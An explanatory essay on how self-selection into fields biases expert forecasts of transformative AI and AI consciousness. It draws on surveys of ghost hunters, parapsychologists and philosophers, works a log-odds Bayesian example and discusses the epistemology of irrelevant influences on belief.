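# Correcting for self-selection in expert forecasts of AI consciousness and transformative AI

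## Why it matters who chooses to become an expert

Self-selection happens when people decide for themselves whether to join a group, so that its members differ from those who stayed out. People choose whether to study artificial intelligence or the philosophy of mind, and some choose a question because they already lean towards an answer. This makes it harder to interpret expert forecasts of when AI will transform the world and whether AI systems will be conscious, because the experts may have held strong views on these questions before they knew much about them.

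Ghost hunters are a simpler case to start with. In *Ghost Hunting Groups and Ghost Hunters in Germany*, Mayer and Nowara (2026) surveyed 39 people who investigate supposedly haunted places in their free time. Almost 85% agreed that the phenomena they encounter are signs of the dead, spirits or other entities, though about half of those agreed only partly. In a May 2025 Gallup poll, 39% of US adults said they believe in ghosts (Yi and Hogenboom-Jones, *Paranormal Phenomena Met With Skepticism in U.S.*). The surveys differ in country and wording, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but ghost hunters do seem much more likely than most people to believe in ghosts.

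If the hunters came to believe in ghosts because of what they found while hunting, their agreement is some evidence about ghosts, but if they believed before they started, it is mostly evidence about who takes up ghost hunting. The survey offers an unusually direct clue about which came first, because 61.5% of the hunters said that experiences from before they took up the hobby played a central role in their decision to start. The clue is not conclusive, since an earlier experience might itself be evidence of ghosts, and years of hunting may have strengthened or weakened the belief. Mayer and Nowara accept that their questionnaire cannot show whether strange experiences produce belief or belief makes people more likely to have strange experiences.

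Asking whether the believers in a field are careful thinkers doesn't help much. *The Views of Parapsychologists* (Irwin, 2014) surveyed 114 members of the main professional association for research on "psi", meaning telepathy, clairvoyance and the like. On average they put the probability that psi is real at 79%, according to *Survey of Parapsychologist's Opinions* (2015), a short review of Irwin's results. *Cognitive styles and psi* (Pehlivanova, Weiler and Greyson, 2024) compared 44 academics who study psi with 35 academic sceptics. The psi researchers averaged 77 out of 100 on a scale of psychic belief and the sceptics averaged 9, but both groups averaged 4.5 out of 5 on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing evidence. These were self-ratings, so the matching scores prove little about how either group reasons, but they weaken the easy explanation that one side is simply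 closed to evidence.

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability, such as a 70% credence that it will rain tomorrow. A prior is the credence a person held before seeing the evidence in question. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which attempts to calculate how likely various systems are to be conscious, states its prior openly. The calculation starts from probabilities centred on one in six, for a chicken and a chatbot alike, and then adjusts them up or down with the evidence on each. Human experts rarely publish their priors, and a survey records only their current credences. The specialist effect is the gap between their answers and those of non-specialists, whatever its cause. Without knowing the priors, it is hard to work out how much of that gap existed before the experts saw the evidence.

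### How specialists come to differ from everyone else

Entry selection is self-selection at the point of choosing a field, when people who already hold a view are more likely to join. Most dog breeders will say that dogs make better pets than cats, and most of them would have said so before they bred dogs. This is a reason to discount a group's view, because the agreement existed before the expertise did. It can happen even when everyone reasons well. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, imagines researchers who share the same priors and weigh evidence perfectly. Those who happen to see the favourable evidence first are the ones who find the field worth entering. A commenter objected that the effect of this luck should disappear, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with common priors would agree once they knew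 one another's opinions. But that requires everyone's beliefs to circulate faster than new evidence arrives, and no real field comes close to this.

Who stays in a field can shift its average view even if nobody changes their mind. A slimming club that polls its members in June hears from the people for whom the diet worked, because the others stopped coming in February. Similarly, if five researchers have 90% credence in a theory and five have 50%, their average is 70%. If three of those at 50% leave, the average rises to about 79%. A reader should discount the field's average for this effect too.

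A subtler form of self-selection can occur when the case for an unusual claim comes in several rounds. *But have they engaged with the arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an account of this in which people who find a round unconvincing leave, and only the rest hear the next one. If each round convinces half of its listeners, then of a thousand people who hear the first, about 31 remain after the fifth, all of them convinced. To those 31, it will look as though everyone who knows the arguments accepts them. They can also answer each doubter's particular objection, because they have heard the reply that the doubter did not stay for. This can happen whether the claim is true or false.

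Response bias is the difference between those who answer a survey and all those who were asked. It is a reason to doubt that a survey represents its field, whatever one thinks of the field itself. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in 2016, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told them: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom later pressed 28 people who had not replied for an answer. Three gave one, and all three expected human-level AI sooner than the average respondent in their group, whereas Dreyfus's letter would suggest that people who don't reply expect it later. Three replies are far too few to rule the bias out. Opinion is also not the only thing that keeps people from answering. Steinert and Ruggeri (2020), who studied why invited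 experts take part in surveys or ignore them, list spare time, confidence and ideas about an expert's role as possible influences besides knowledge.

A learning effect is the change in a person's belief caused by evidence and arguments met while studying the question. Learning effects are the reason to trust specialists at all. When a mechanic listens to an engine and says the timing belt is about to fail, the car's owner should believe it, because the mechanic has heard many engines and seen what happened to them. Learning effects are easiest to recognise when people move away from their initial beliefs. In *Why I have given up*, Blackmore (2001) describes entering parapsychology as a believer in telepathy and the soul, losing those beliefs, looking for evidence against her new scepticism, and leaving after 25 years. Entry selection cannot explain a change like hers. But her leaving is also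 a case of retention, so a later poll of working parapsychologists would miss someone whose mind the evidence had changed.

Finally, colleagues and careers can influence what experts believe. An estate agent who says that now is a good time to buy may be right and sincere, but earns money from sales. Blackmore tested a pendant that supposedly protected its wearer from stress and harmful radiation. Twelve women wore pendants for several weeks, six real and six fake, and the manufacturer and the distributor then tried to identify the real ones from the women's results. They got four right, where guessing would give three on average. They seemed honest to Blackmore, but they explained the failure away by saying that one wearer must have blocked the pendant's energy and another had needed more time. She thinks sceptics who have built careers on debunking would find it just as hard to give up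 their view.

Pressure of this kind is a reason to discount experts' forecasts. Agreement among friends is another, because ten colleagues who have talked one another into a view don't provide ten independent judgments. But colleagues also share real evidence, and when they do, their influence counts as learning.

In practice these causes occur together. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) in *Futures with Digital Minds*. Most participants had some connection to communities that take the possibility of digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad give three explanations: interested people seek out these communities, the communities are echo chambers, or people who engage deeply with the subject become more concerned because the arguments for concern are good. They say they cannot tell which explanation is right.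 The first two would be reasons to lower the group's estimates, and the third would be a reason to accept them.

Self-selection also doesn't always bias forecasts in the same direction. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, which would make the field's forecast dates for human-level AI too early. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk, suggests that career selection could also lower AI researchers' estimates of the harm AI might do, presumably because people who find the technology frightening are less keen to build it. The same researcher could plausibly expect progress too soon and underestimate its dangers. But experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their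 colleagues, a bias that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, warns may affect its own sample.

### Forecasts that time can check

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Surveys usually ask about human-level AI instead, which is roughly AI that can do what people can do, but their wording varies. One series of surveys asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much harder standard to meet than the one Caviola and Saad used, which was matching or outperforming people at almost all economically valuable tasks.

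Such surveys normally report a median forecast, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If five experts name 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2200, the median is 2040, whereas the mean is 2073. Using the median prevents one extreme answer from greatly changing the result, but it doesn't protect against selection. If the two most doubtful experts, who named 2060 and 2200, had never joined the field, the median would be 2035.

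People will be able to observe the arrival of transformative AI, however it is defined, in output, employment and what machines can do. They may disagree about the exact year, but a forecast that it will come by 2040 will eventually turn out right or wrong. That makes it possible, in principle, to assess calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But assessing calibration takes many settled questions, and the arrival of human-level AI is a single event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, notes that experts necessarily lack a track record on that prediction. For now, readers have to judge experts by their forecasts on nearer-term questions and hope that the skill carries over.

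Forecasts about AI consciousness are even harder to check. A system has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste salt or be in pain. Watching an AI's behaviour may never reveal whether it has such experience, since a program trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness*, argues that solid evidence is so scarce that the only justifiable stance is agnosticism. According to a University of Cambridge summary of his argument, a valid test will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and notes that the science is unsettled even for some humans, such as patients with disorders of consciousness. The Digital Consciousness Model is based on the more optimistic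 view that indicators can raise or lower the probability we assign to AI consciousness, but a change in probability would not establish whether a forecast was correct.

Caviola and Saad add that the standard can shift. Human ability sets the standard for human-level AI, and the list of things that people can do and machines cannot is shrinking. There is no agreed list of requirements for consciousness, so a doubter can always ask for more, whatever a system achieves.

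If self-selection has made AI researchers too optimistic about dates, people will notice when the dates pass. But if it has made specialists in digital minds too ready to see minds in machines, or too reluctant, there may never be a comparable event to correct them. Psychical research is better placed, since Blackmore could test the pendants. Caviola and Saad suggest that future surveys include related questions that do get answers, such as whether the rights of digital minds will become a live political issue within two years. Good forecasts on those questions would show that a specialist understands politics, but it is less clear what they would show about consciousness.

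### Who counts as an outsider

One way to correct for self-selection is to ask outsiders, meaning people who estimate an answer without having specialised in the question. They could be members of the general public, generalist forecasters or researchers in other disciplines, but none of these groups is neutral by default.

Surveying the public has one real advantage over surveying experts, because people don't choose to join the public. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults about AI and subjective experience. Self-selection should hardly affect the second group. But those adults still had priors, and most had probably done little to test them. Small changes in a survey can shift such answers. Gallup has found that people seem to think differently about ghosts when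 they are asked about religion first. People also choose which experts to learn from. In an experiment that Nicholson describes in *We Only Trust Experts If They Agree with Us*, participants judged whether a scientist with a given set of credentials was really an expert. When he accepted climate change, participants who thought economic activity could not hurt the environment were 70% less likely to say he was. When a scientist with the same credentials was a sceptic, participants on the other side were less likely to consider him an expert.

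Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They also selected themselves by choosing to enter tournaments, but they were then selected for accuracy, which is the right criterion. Their skill on questions that resolve within a few years may not extend to questions that take decades or never resolve, and they may lack relevant knowledge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* relied on specialists because its 24 categories of risk required technical understanding, but it notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, a gap that does not by itself show which group is wrong.

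Researchers in other fields know how to handle evidence and have usually had no more stake in the question than anyone else, but they are also self-selected, because they chose not to enter the field. If optimists about AI go into AI, the scientists they leave behind are on average a little too pessimistic, as AI Impacts notes, though this bias is smaller than the one among AI researchers because the remaining group is much larger. The problem is worse when the outsiders come from an organised opposition. Pehlivanova and colleagues recruited their academic sceptics mainly from the fellows of the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, a body that elects people partly for their contributions to the sceptical movement. Their average of 9 out of 100 is about as poor a guide to the views of scientists in general as the psi researchers' average of 77. In an older poll of members of the American Association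 for the Advancement of Science, which the same paper cites, 4% called extra-sensory perception an established fact and another 25% thought it a likely possibility.

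## How self-selection shifts an expert average

### The case that AI researchers are too optimistic

A person's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on things less related to that knowledge, such as their general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. If optimists are more likely to go into AI, as AI Impacts argues, AI researchers would be more optimistic than other people even before learning anything about the field. Their forecasts would then tend to be more optimistic than those of randomly chosen people who became equally well informed.

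Comparing AI researchers with the general public would mix up the effects of what researchers know with the effects of what they were like before they entered the field. Similarly, conscripts are more useful than volunteers for studying how military training changes people's opinions of war, because many volunteers liked the army before they joined. No one is assigned to AI research at random, so the randomly chosen but well-informed people in this argument are hypothetical.

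The same reasoning applies within the field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly another name for human-level AI. Researchers who expect AGI soon are presumably more inclined to work on it, so AGI researchers should be more biased than AI researchers in general.

AI Impacts limits the argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgement rather than an explicit procedure that others can check for bias, but it thinks most AI forecasts rest on judgement. It adds that self-selection distorts the overall picture only when some groups make more of the forecasts than others; if surveys reached everyone, the optimists inside AI and the pessimists outside it would balance out. But 80% of the surveys it had recorded went to AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those went to AGI researchers. It found that the groups' forecasts differ in the direction it expected, though it grants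 that expertise could explain this.

### A worked example

This verbal argument doesn't show how closely optimism and career choice must be linked for the bias to matter. An example with invented numbers can help, using a yes-or-no claim such as that human-level AI will arrive by a certain year. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A credence of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 73% is about 1 and 27% is about −1.

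Suppose that before anyone chooses a career, log-odds in the population follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The average person then has a credence of 27%, and about two thirds of people are between 12% and 50%. (Every average in this example is an average of log-odds, converted into a percentage at the end. Averaging the percentages directly would give about 30% instead of 27%.)

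In the extreme case, belief alone decides who enters the field, so the one person in ten who enters comes from the tenth of the population with the highest credences. The top tenth of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, where the height of the curve is 0.1755. Dividing that height by the share of people above the cutoff gives their average distance above the mean, 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755. The population mean is −1 in log-odds, so the entrants average −1 + 1.755 = 0.755, or 68%. Dividing the same height by the share who stay out shows that they average 0.1755 / 0.9 = 0.195 below the mean, which is −1.195, or 23%.

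Few people choose a career because of a single belief; they also consider their skills, the pay and where their friends are going. In a simple model, everyone has a score for how much the field appeals to them, and the tenth with the highest scores enter. The score has a correlation of 0.3 with belief, which is fairly weak, since belief accounts for only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in scores. Entrants average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean score, so their beliefs average 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 above the mean belief. Their average is therefore −1 + 0.53 = −0.47, or 38%. Everyone else averages 0.3 × 0.195 = 0.06 below the mean belief, which is −1.06, or 26%.

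The entrants now study the subject and meet evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a credence, multiplies the odds by this ratio, which adds the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds. The entrants' log-odds rise from −0.47 to 0.63, a credence of 65%. The last two columns below show where each group would be if everyone in it saw the same evidence.

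| Group | Log-odds before | Credence before | Log-odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | −0.47 | 38% | 0.63 | 65% |
| Whole population | −1.00 | 27% | 0.10 | 52% |
| Those who stayed out | −1.06 | 26% | 0.04 | 51% |

In reality only the specialists have seen the evidence, so a survey would get an answer of 65% from them and 26% from the outsiders. The average person would say 52% after seeing the evidence. The specialists are above that because their estimates were high to begin with, and the outsiders are below it because they haven't seen the evidence. The midpoint between the two groups in log-odds is 45%, which is also too low.

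The same two survey answers could also come from a field with no self-selection. If everyone had started at 26% and the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 5.4 instead of 3, the specialists would again say 65%, and there would be nothing to correct. Correcting a real survey therefore requires an estimate of how strongly belief affects entry into the field, which the survey's averages don't provide.

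The bias is also larger in a smaller field, because the entrants come from further out on the curve. If only one person in a hundred enters, with the same correlation of 0.3, the entrants start at 45% instead of 38%. This is one reason to expect a larger bias in a small speciality such as AGI research than in AI as a whole.

### Whether the gap closes as specialists learn

On a yes-or-no question, the initial gap in log-odds between entrants and the average person doesn't shrink as they learn more from the same evidence. Each piece of evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so two people who start 0.53 apart stay 0.53 apart. The specialists' odds will therefore always be about 1.7 times those of an average person who has seen the same evidence.

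Self-selection is mainly a problem when the evidence is weak, because strong evidence can bring the two groups' estimates close together. With a likelihood ratio of 100 instead of 3, the average person would reach 97% and the specialists 98%, and few decisions would depend on that difference.

All this assumes people agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose a chatbot describes pain fluently. An enthusiast may think this is three times as likely if the chatbot is conscious as if it isn't, while a doubter thinks it is equally likely either way, because the chatbot learned from human writing. After they read the same transcript, the gap between their log-odds has grown by 1.10.

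When people estimate a quantity from plentiful data, their initial expectations come to matter little. Two people move to a town, and one expects the bus ride to work to take 10 minutes on average while the other expects 20. Each gives this expectation about as much weight as five rides. After n rides, each person's estimate is a weighted average, with a weight of 5/(5 + n) on the original expectation and the rest on the observed rides. Since they ride the same buses, the gap between their estimates is 10 × 5/(5 + n) minutes, which falls to 5 minutes after five rides and to 1 minute after 45.

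Bayes' rule works the same way in both cases. If the two passengers compared any two averages, say 14 and 15 minutes, the first would still favour the shorter one more than the second did, by the same factor as on the day they arrived. But by then the rides have made most other averages very unlikely, and the original disagreement hardly matters within the narrow range that remains.

The date of human-level AI is also a quantity, but nobody can observe it 45 times. Forecasters can measure some of the factors that affect it, such as how quickly scores on a given test have risen, and optimists and pessimists should come to agree on those. They have much less data on how close the remaining problems are to being solved. For AI consciousness, there are no confirmed cases to count, so specialists' starting points could influence their answers indefinitely.

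### Objections

People often take up a subject because they have already seen good evidence, but the worked example treats the entrants' higher starting credence as a matter of temperament. A geologist, for example, may decide to study a volcano after watching it smoke. The philosopher Silva (2016) points out that learning where a belief came from can improve a person's grounds for holding it. The geologist's grounds could improve in this way if she learned that she believes the volcano is active because it is.

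If the entrants' whole head start of 0.53 in the example came from seeing nearly half of the field's evidence before they joined, they would have only the rest left to learn. They would finish at 52%, the same as the average person after seeing all of it. Seeing evidence early does not bias someone's final answer, as long as they don't count it again when they meet it in a textbook.

This defence works less well when luck decides who sees the favourable evidence, as in *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*. Suppose a thousand people each toss the same fair coin ten times, and everyone who gets eight or more heads joins a society that studies biased coins. About 55 people will qualify. Each has real evidence that the coin favours heads and reasonably concludes that it does, but the society's average opinion is badly wrong because it leaves out the other 945 people's tosses. Something similar could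 happen in AI. One chemistry student might see a program do something astonishing and switch to AI, while another sees it fail at simple arithmetic and stays in chemistry. One would have to ask the second student what he saw to know whether the first student's early evidence supports her field's average view.

The coin society's members would at least discover their mistake if they kept tossing, because repeated tosses provide plenty of data on a coin's bias.

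Outsiders are a selected group too, because believers have left to join the field. But the shifts in the two groups must cancel out across the whole population, so if a tenth of people enter, the average among those who stay out moves only a ninth as far as the average among those who enter. With a correlation of 0.3, the outsiders' average falls from 27% to 26%, which is too little to worry about. AI Impacts' view that most of the bias lies in the smaller group rests on this arithmetic.

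However, that reassurance depends on the outsiders being a large group. Suppose a survey uses a few hundred generalist forecasters as its outsiders. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI will soon transform the world may well quit forecasting to work on AI, and a few dozen such departures are a large share of a small pool. If the three in ten with the highest credences left, the pool's average would fall from 27% to 18%. The size of the drop depends on the fraction of the pool that has left, and a survey of only the current members can't measure that fraction.

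A harder objection to answer is that the entrants' prior may have been better than everyone else's. The 52% figure is right only if the average person's 27% was a sensible starting point. People who become locksmiths may well have thought as teenagers that most locks are easy to open, and if so, they were right. Averaging in the prior of the public, which trusts locks too much, would make the locksmiths' opinion less accurate.

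One supposedly independent factor in the original argument, an understanding of technological history, is a kind of knowledge, and if the people who have it tend to go into AI, the field is better for it. General optimism seems harder to defend, but even optimists can be right about a particular technology. So the argument gives a good reason to think that AI researchers are more optimistic than randomly chosen people would be after the same training, but much less reason to think that those people would be closer to the truth. Showing that would require evidence that the researchers' starting point was a bad one, beyond the fact that their conclusions seem too optimistic.

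### When the origin of a belief should reduce trust in it

Knowing that their field attracts optimists may not be enough for AI researchers to escape that influence on their own beliefs. De Cruz raises the same doubt about inherited religious beliefs in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*. She discusses the theologian al-Ghazālī, who wrote around 1100 that he stopped feeling bound by his inherited beliefs when he saw that Christian children always grew up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and Muslim children Muslims. He assumed that noticing such an influence was enough to escape it, which De Cruz doubts.

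Explaining a belief doesn't always discredit it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. His memory both causes the belief and is a good reason for it.

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, essentially on a whim. He later realised that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject the distinction, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and it disturbed him that he probably wouldn't have if he had gone to Harvard.

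*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as anything that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Cohen's choice of university fits this definition. So does the cheerful temperament of a student who goes into AI, though she formed her belief before choosing her field, whereas Cohen formed his after choosing a university. Such influences are so common that if they all discredited the beliefs they affected, hardly any beliefs would survive.

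To separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones, Vavova describes an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data so convincing that she buys her grandmother a puppy. She then learns by email that half the participants saw hidden images that made them read the data favourably, and that the experimenters can't tell which half she was in. She should become less confident. She can't argue that pet therapy obviously works and that she must therefore have been in the half that didn't see the images, because she now has reason to doubt her judgement of the data. The experimenter, by contrast, has no particular reason to think that anyone has tampered with her own judgement, and the mere possibility of error is not enough reason for her to change her mind.

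Vavova concludes from this that people should revise their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Whether their confidence should fall, rise or stay the same depends on the case. A stricter principle would require people to have independent reason to think that they are *not* mistaken. She rejects it because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs at once, and it would lead to doubting everything.

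By this standard, Cohen should have become less confident. He thought the two universities were equally good places to learn philosophy, but their students had come to opposite opinions, so at least one university was leading its students to a wrong one. He could have stayed confident if he had known, for example, that Harvard's professors were charismatic enough to make their students believe anything and that Oxford's were dull.

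The principle supports some discount for AI researchers, because the reason for thinking that optimists enter the field doesn't depend on any view about when human-level AI will arrive. But the principle doesn't determine how large the discount should be. Vavova remarks that a 70% chance of having seen the hidden images should worry a participant much more than a 30% chance. Similarly, the discount in the worked example depends on the correlation between belief and entry. A correlation of 0.3 lowers the specialists' figure from 65% to 52%, and a correlation of zero requires no discount.

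Vavova argues that a belief can be suspect even when everyone shares it, as when a dictator has brainwashed a whole population. This is a reply to White, who, according to Vavova, thinks that the origin of a belief gives no reason by itself to doubt it. On White's view, Cohen should be bothered that equally intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, and how he came to be at Oxford gives him no further reason for doubt. If that were right, a reader of expert forecasts could ignore self-selection and look only at how much the experts disagree with other well-informed people. Vavova's reply seems right, and it matters particularly for expert surveys, because a field whose doubters have all left will show very little disagreement without being any more trustworthy.

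The most serious challenge to discounting comes from permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational conclusion. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends it with examples such as palaeontologists who have read the same papers and disagree, without any of them necessarily being irrational, about what killed the dinosaurs. She also finds it implausible that reason alone could fix the exact number of black ravens, say 28, that someone must see before believing that all ravens are black. Permissivism seems plausible for questions about AI consciousness too. Two researchers could read the same literature and settle on probabilities of 20% and 60%, and it would be hard to show that either had made a mistake.

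Schoenfield distinguishes two worries that someone might have on learning where a belief came from, that it might be irrational and that it might be false. She argues that only the first should make people lower their confidence. She imagines a perfectly rational man, alone in a cave, who considers the evidence about God and concludes that God exists. If atheism is an equally rational response to the same evidence, then once he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting his conclusion to be true. But if the worry that it might be false required him to give up his belief, nobody could hold a belief on any question where reasonable people may differ, whether or not an irrelevant influence was at work. So on this view, a believer whose religious upbringing gave her rational standards can keep her faith even though she knows she would have been an atheist if she had grown up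 elsewhere.

Schoenfield is less sure about Cohen. Cohen formed his belief as an adult, when he already had settled standards for weighing arguments. His time at Oxford may have led him to a belief that conflicts with them, which would make it irrational even by his own standards. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who has been an optimist since childhood may be in a stronger position than one who became an optimist in her first month at an AI company.

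White is on the other side of this debate. According to De Cruz, he compares irrelevant influences to a pill that makes whoever swallows it believe or disbelieve a claim at random. She replies that a belief from a pill would be isolated, whereas beliefs from an upbringing are connected to many others.

Even if permissivism is correct, it can justify an expert's credence without giving other people reason to adopt it. A researcher with 65% credence may be entirely reasonable, but so may researchers with very different credences, and someone deciding how to prepare for human-level AI wants to know how likely it is. Schoenfield herself says that a permissivist should defer to a rational expert with more evidence only if the expert also weighs evidence the same way she does. For example, an atheist can grant that the local priest knows far more about the Bible than she does and still not take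 his word on whether Jesus performed miracles.

This suggests accepting the specialists' evidence but not their prior. If a reader's own prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and she trusts the specialists' judgement that their evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, she should move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%, rather than to the 65% they report. But her prior may itself come from her parents, her newspaper or a film she saw as a teenager, and Vavova's principle applies to her as much as to the specialists.

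It is often unclear whether an irrelevant factor has distorted a belief. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about such a factor is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. It can still be a reason to investigate further. Someone who knows that a field attracts believers, but not how strongly, could start by asking its members what they thought before they joined.

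## What surveys of philosophers show about specialists

Philosophy is a convenient discipline for measuring specialist effects because specialists and their colleagues in other areas answered the same questions in one large survey. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Each respondent received 40 main questions and ten drawn at random from another 60, with the option of answering all 100.

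Philosophers outside a specialty have had much the same training as the specialists, so education explains less of the gap between their views than it would in a comparison with the general public. The gap also leaves out the effect of anything both groups learned about the specialty. A philosopher of law, for example, has probably taken a course on the mind.

The PhilPapers survey first ran in 2009, with 30 questions. PhilPapers' official list of papers about the survey, *2009 and 2020 articles*, includes none on a later round, so the newest answers about machines date from the autumn of 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

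Asking a few philosophers what their colleagues think would be a poor substitute for surveying the profession. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports that philosophers had quite inaccurate ideas of how their colleagues' views were distributed.

### How far specialists differ from their colleagues

The table gives some of the differences from 2020. The percentages include people who only lean towards an answer and leave out those who chose none of the listed answers.

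| Answer | Speciality | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | Philosophy of religion | 78% | 17% |
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | Decision theory | 23% | 46% |
| The Chinese room understands | Philosophy of cognitive science | 40% | 19% |
| Some current AI systems are conscious | Philosophy of mind | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Some fish are conscious | Philosophy of mind | 78% | 66% |
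| Aesthetic value is objective | Aesthetics | 75% | 53% |
| Classical logic | Logic | 54% | 73% |
| Scientific realism | Philosophy of science | 77% | 84% |

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is almost never wrong has prepared two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. One-boxers take only the second box because people who do so nearly always end up rich, while two-boxers take both because their choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

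The Chinese room is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese, so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding Chinese, and the same question applies to a computer running a program.

The questions about fish and AI systems come from a list of possible minds, from adult humans to particles. Respondents marked the groups that they thought have at least some conscious members. Classical logic is the standard textbook system, in which every statement is either true or false. Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful scientific theories describe the world as it is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons.

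The gap on God is unusually large. Bourget and Chalmers list 88 answers on which specialists and other philosophers differed by more than chance would easily explain. The median gap among these is about 12 percentage points, and only three exceed 30, all in the philosophy of religion. On many other questions, the two groups did not clearly differ. For example, about 70% of philosophers accept permissivism, and epistemologists, who study what it is rational to believe, did not differ significantly from the rest.

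Specialists do not always favour what they study. Logicians are less inclined than other philosophers to accept classical logic, and philosophers of science are less inclined to accept scientific realism. Metaphilosophers, who study philosophy itself, are more likely than others to think there is no philosophical knowledge (12% against 3.5%).

### Selection or learning

Bourget and Chalmers think there is perhaps a case for giving specialists' opinions special weight where specialising has shaped their views, rather than their views leading them to specialise. But they warn that their data "do not speak directly to the direction of influence."

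For belief in God, the published percentages show how much self-selection or learning would be needed to explain the specialists' views. Of the respondents who chose theism or atheism, about 29% of the theists specialise in the philosophy of religion, compared with about 2% of the atheists. If nobody ever changed their mind, theists would have to be about 12 times as likely as atheists to take up the subject. That ratio is large but believable, since a believer has an obvious reason to spend a career thinking about God, while an atheist may feel that the subject has nothing in it. If learning explained the whole difference, the specialists would have started out like everyone else, with 17 theists in every hundred, and 61 of the other 83 would have come to believe in God along the way. Conversion on that scale seems much less likely, although a combination of self-selection and learning would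 require less of each.

Philosophers of religion also differ from their colleagues on matters that have little to do with whether God exists. Specialising in religion correlates negatively with the view that first-trimester abortion is permissible (−0.42), about as strongly as it correlates with theism (0.40). It correlates more weakly, at around 0.2, with favouring capitalism and with accepting capital punishment. A philosopher converted by an argument for God's existence might well change her mind about abortion, but it is harder to see why she would change it about capitalism. This suggests that many of these specialists already held a broad set of shared views when they entered the field. Nationality may explain part of the pattern, because American philosophers are more likely than others both to believe in God and to accept capital punishment.

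Newcomb's problem is different, because few people have an opinion about it until they meet it in a philosophy class. It seems more likely that most of the gap develops while people study decision theory, though someone might take to two-boxing as an undergraduate and go into the field as a result. The gap would then be a learning effect if the arguments for two-boxing are good. If students mostly picked up the view from their teachers, decision theorists are in the same position as Cohen, who accepted what Oxford students of his generation accepted. The sample is also small, since the published figures imply that only about 55 decision theorists chose one of the two answers.

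Both explanations are plausible for the Chinese room results. Philosophers of cognitive science are also more likely than their colleagues to be physicalists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical. People who already suspect that the mind is a kind of machine have a good reason to study cognitive science, but years of studying how brains process information might also make a machine that understands seem less strange. Still, 60% of the specialists who took a side said that the room doesn't understand.

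Philosophers of mind were more willing than their colleagues to attribute consciousness to animals, including fish, flies (45% versus 34%) and worms (30% versus 24%), but less willing to attribute it to current AI systems. This counts against the idea that people who study minds are simply eager to find them, since that eagerness would have made them more willing in both cases. Knowledge of the subject could explain the pattern, but so could a prior conviction that consciousness depends on biology.

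This result is easy to overrate, because only about 240 philosophers of mind answered the question, so 0.9% is about two people. The question was also about the AI systems of 2020, which almost nobody in any speciality thought were conscious. Opinion was much more divided about future AI systems. Of all respondents, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some will be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Philosophers of mind did not differ significantly from the others on this, but with samples of this size, a gap of up to about seven points could easily have gone undetected.

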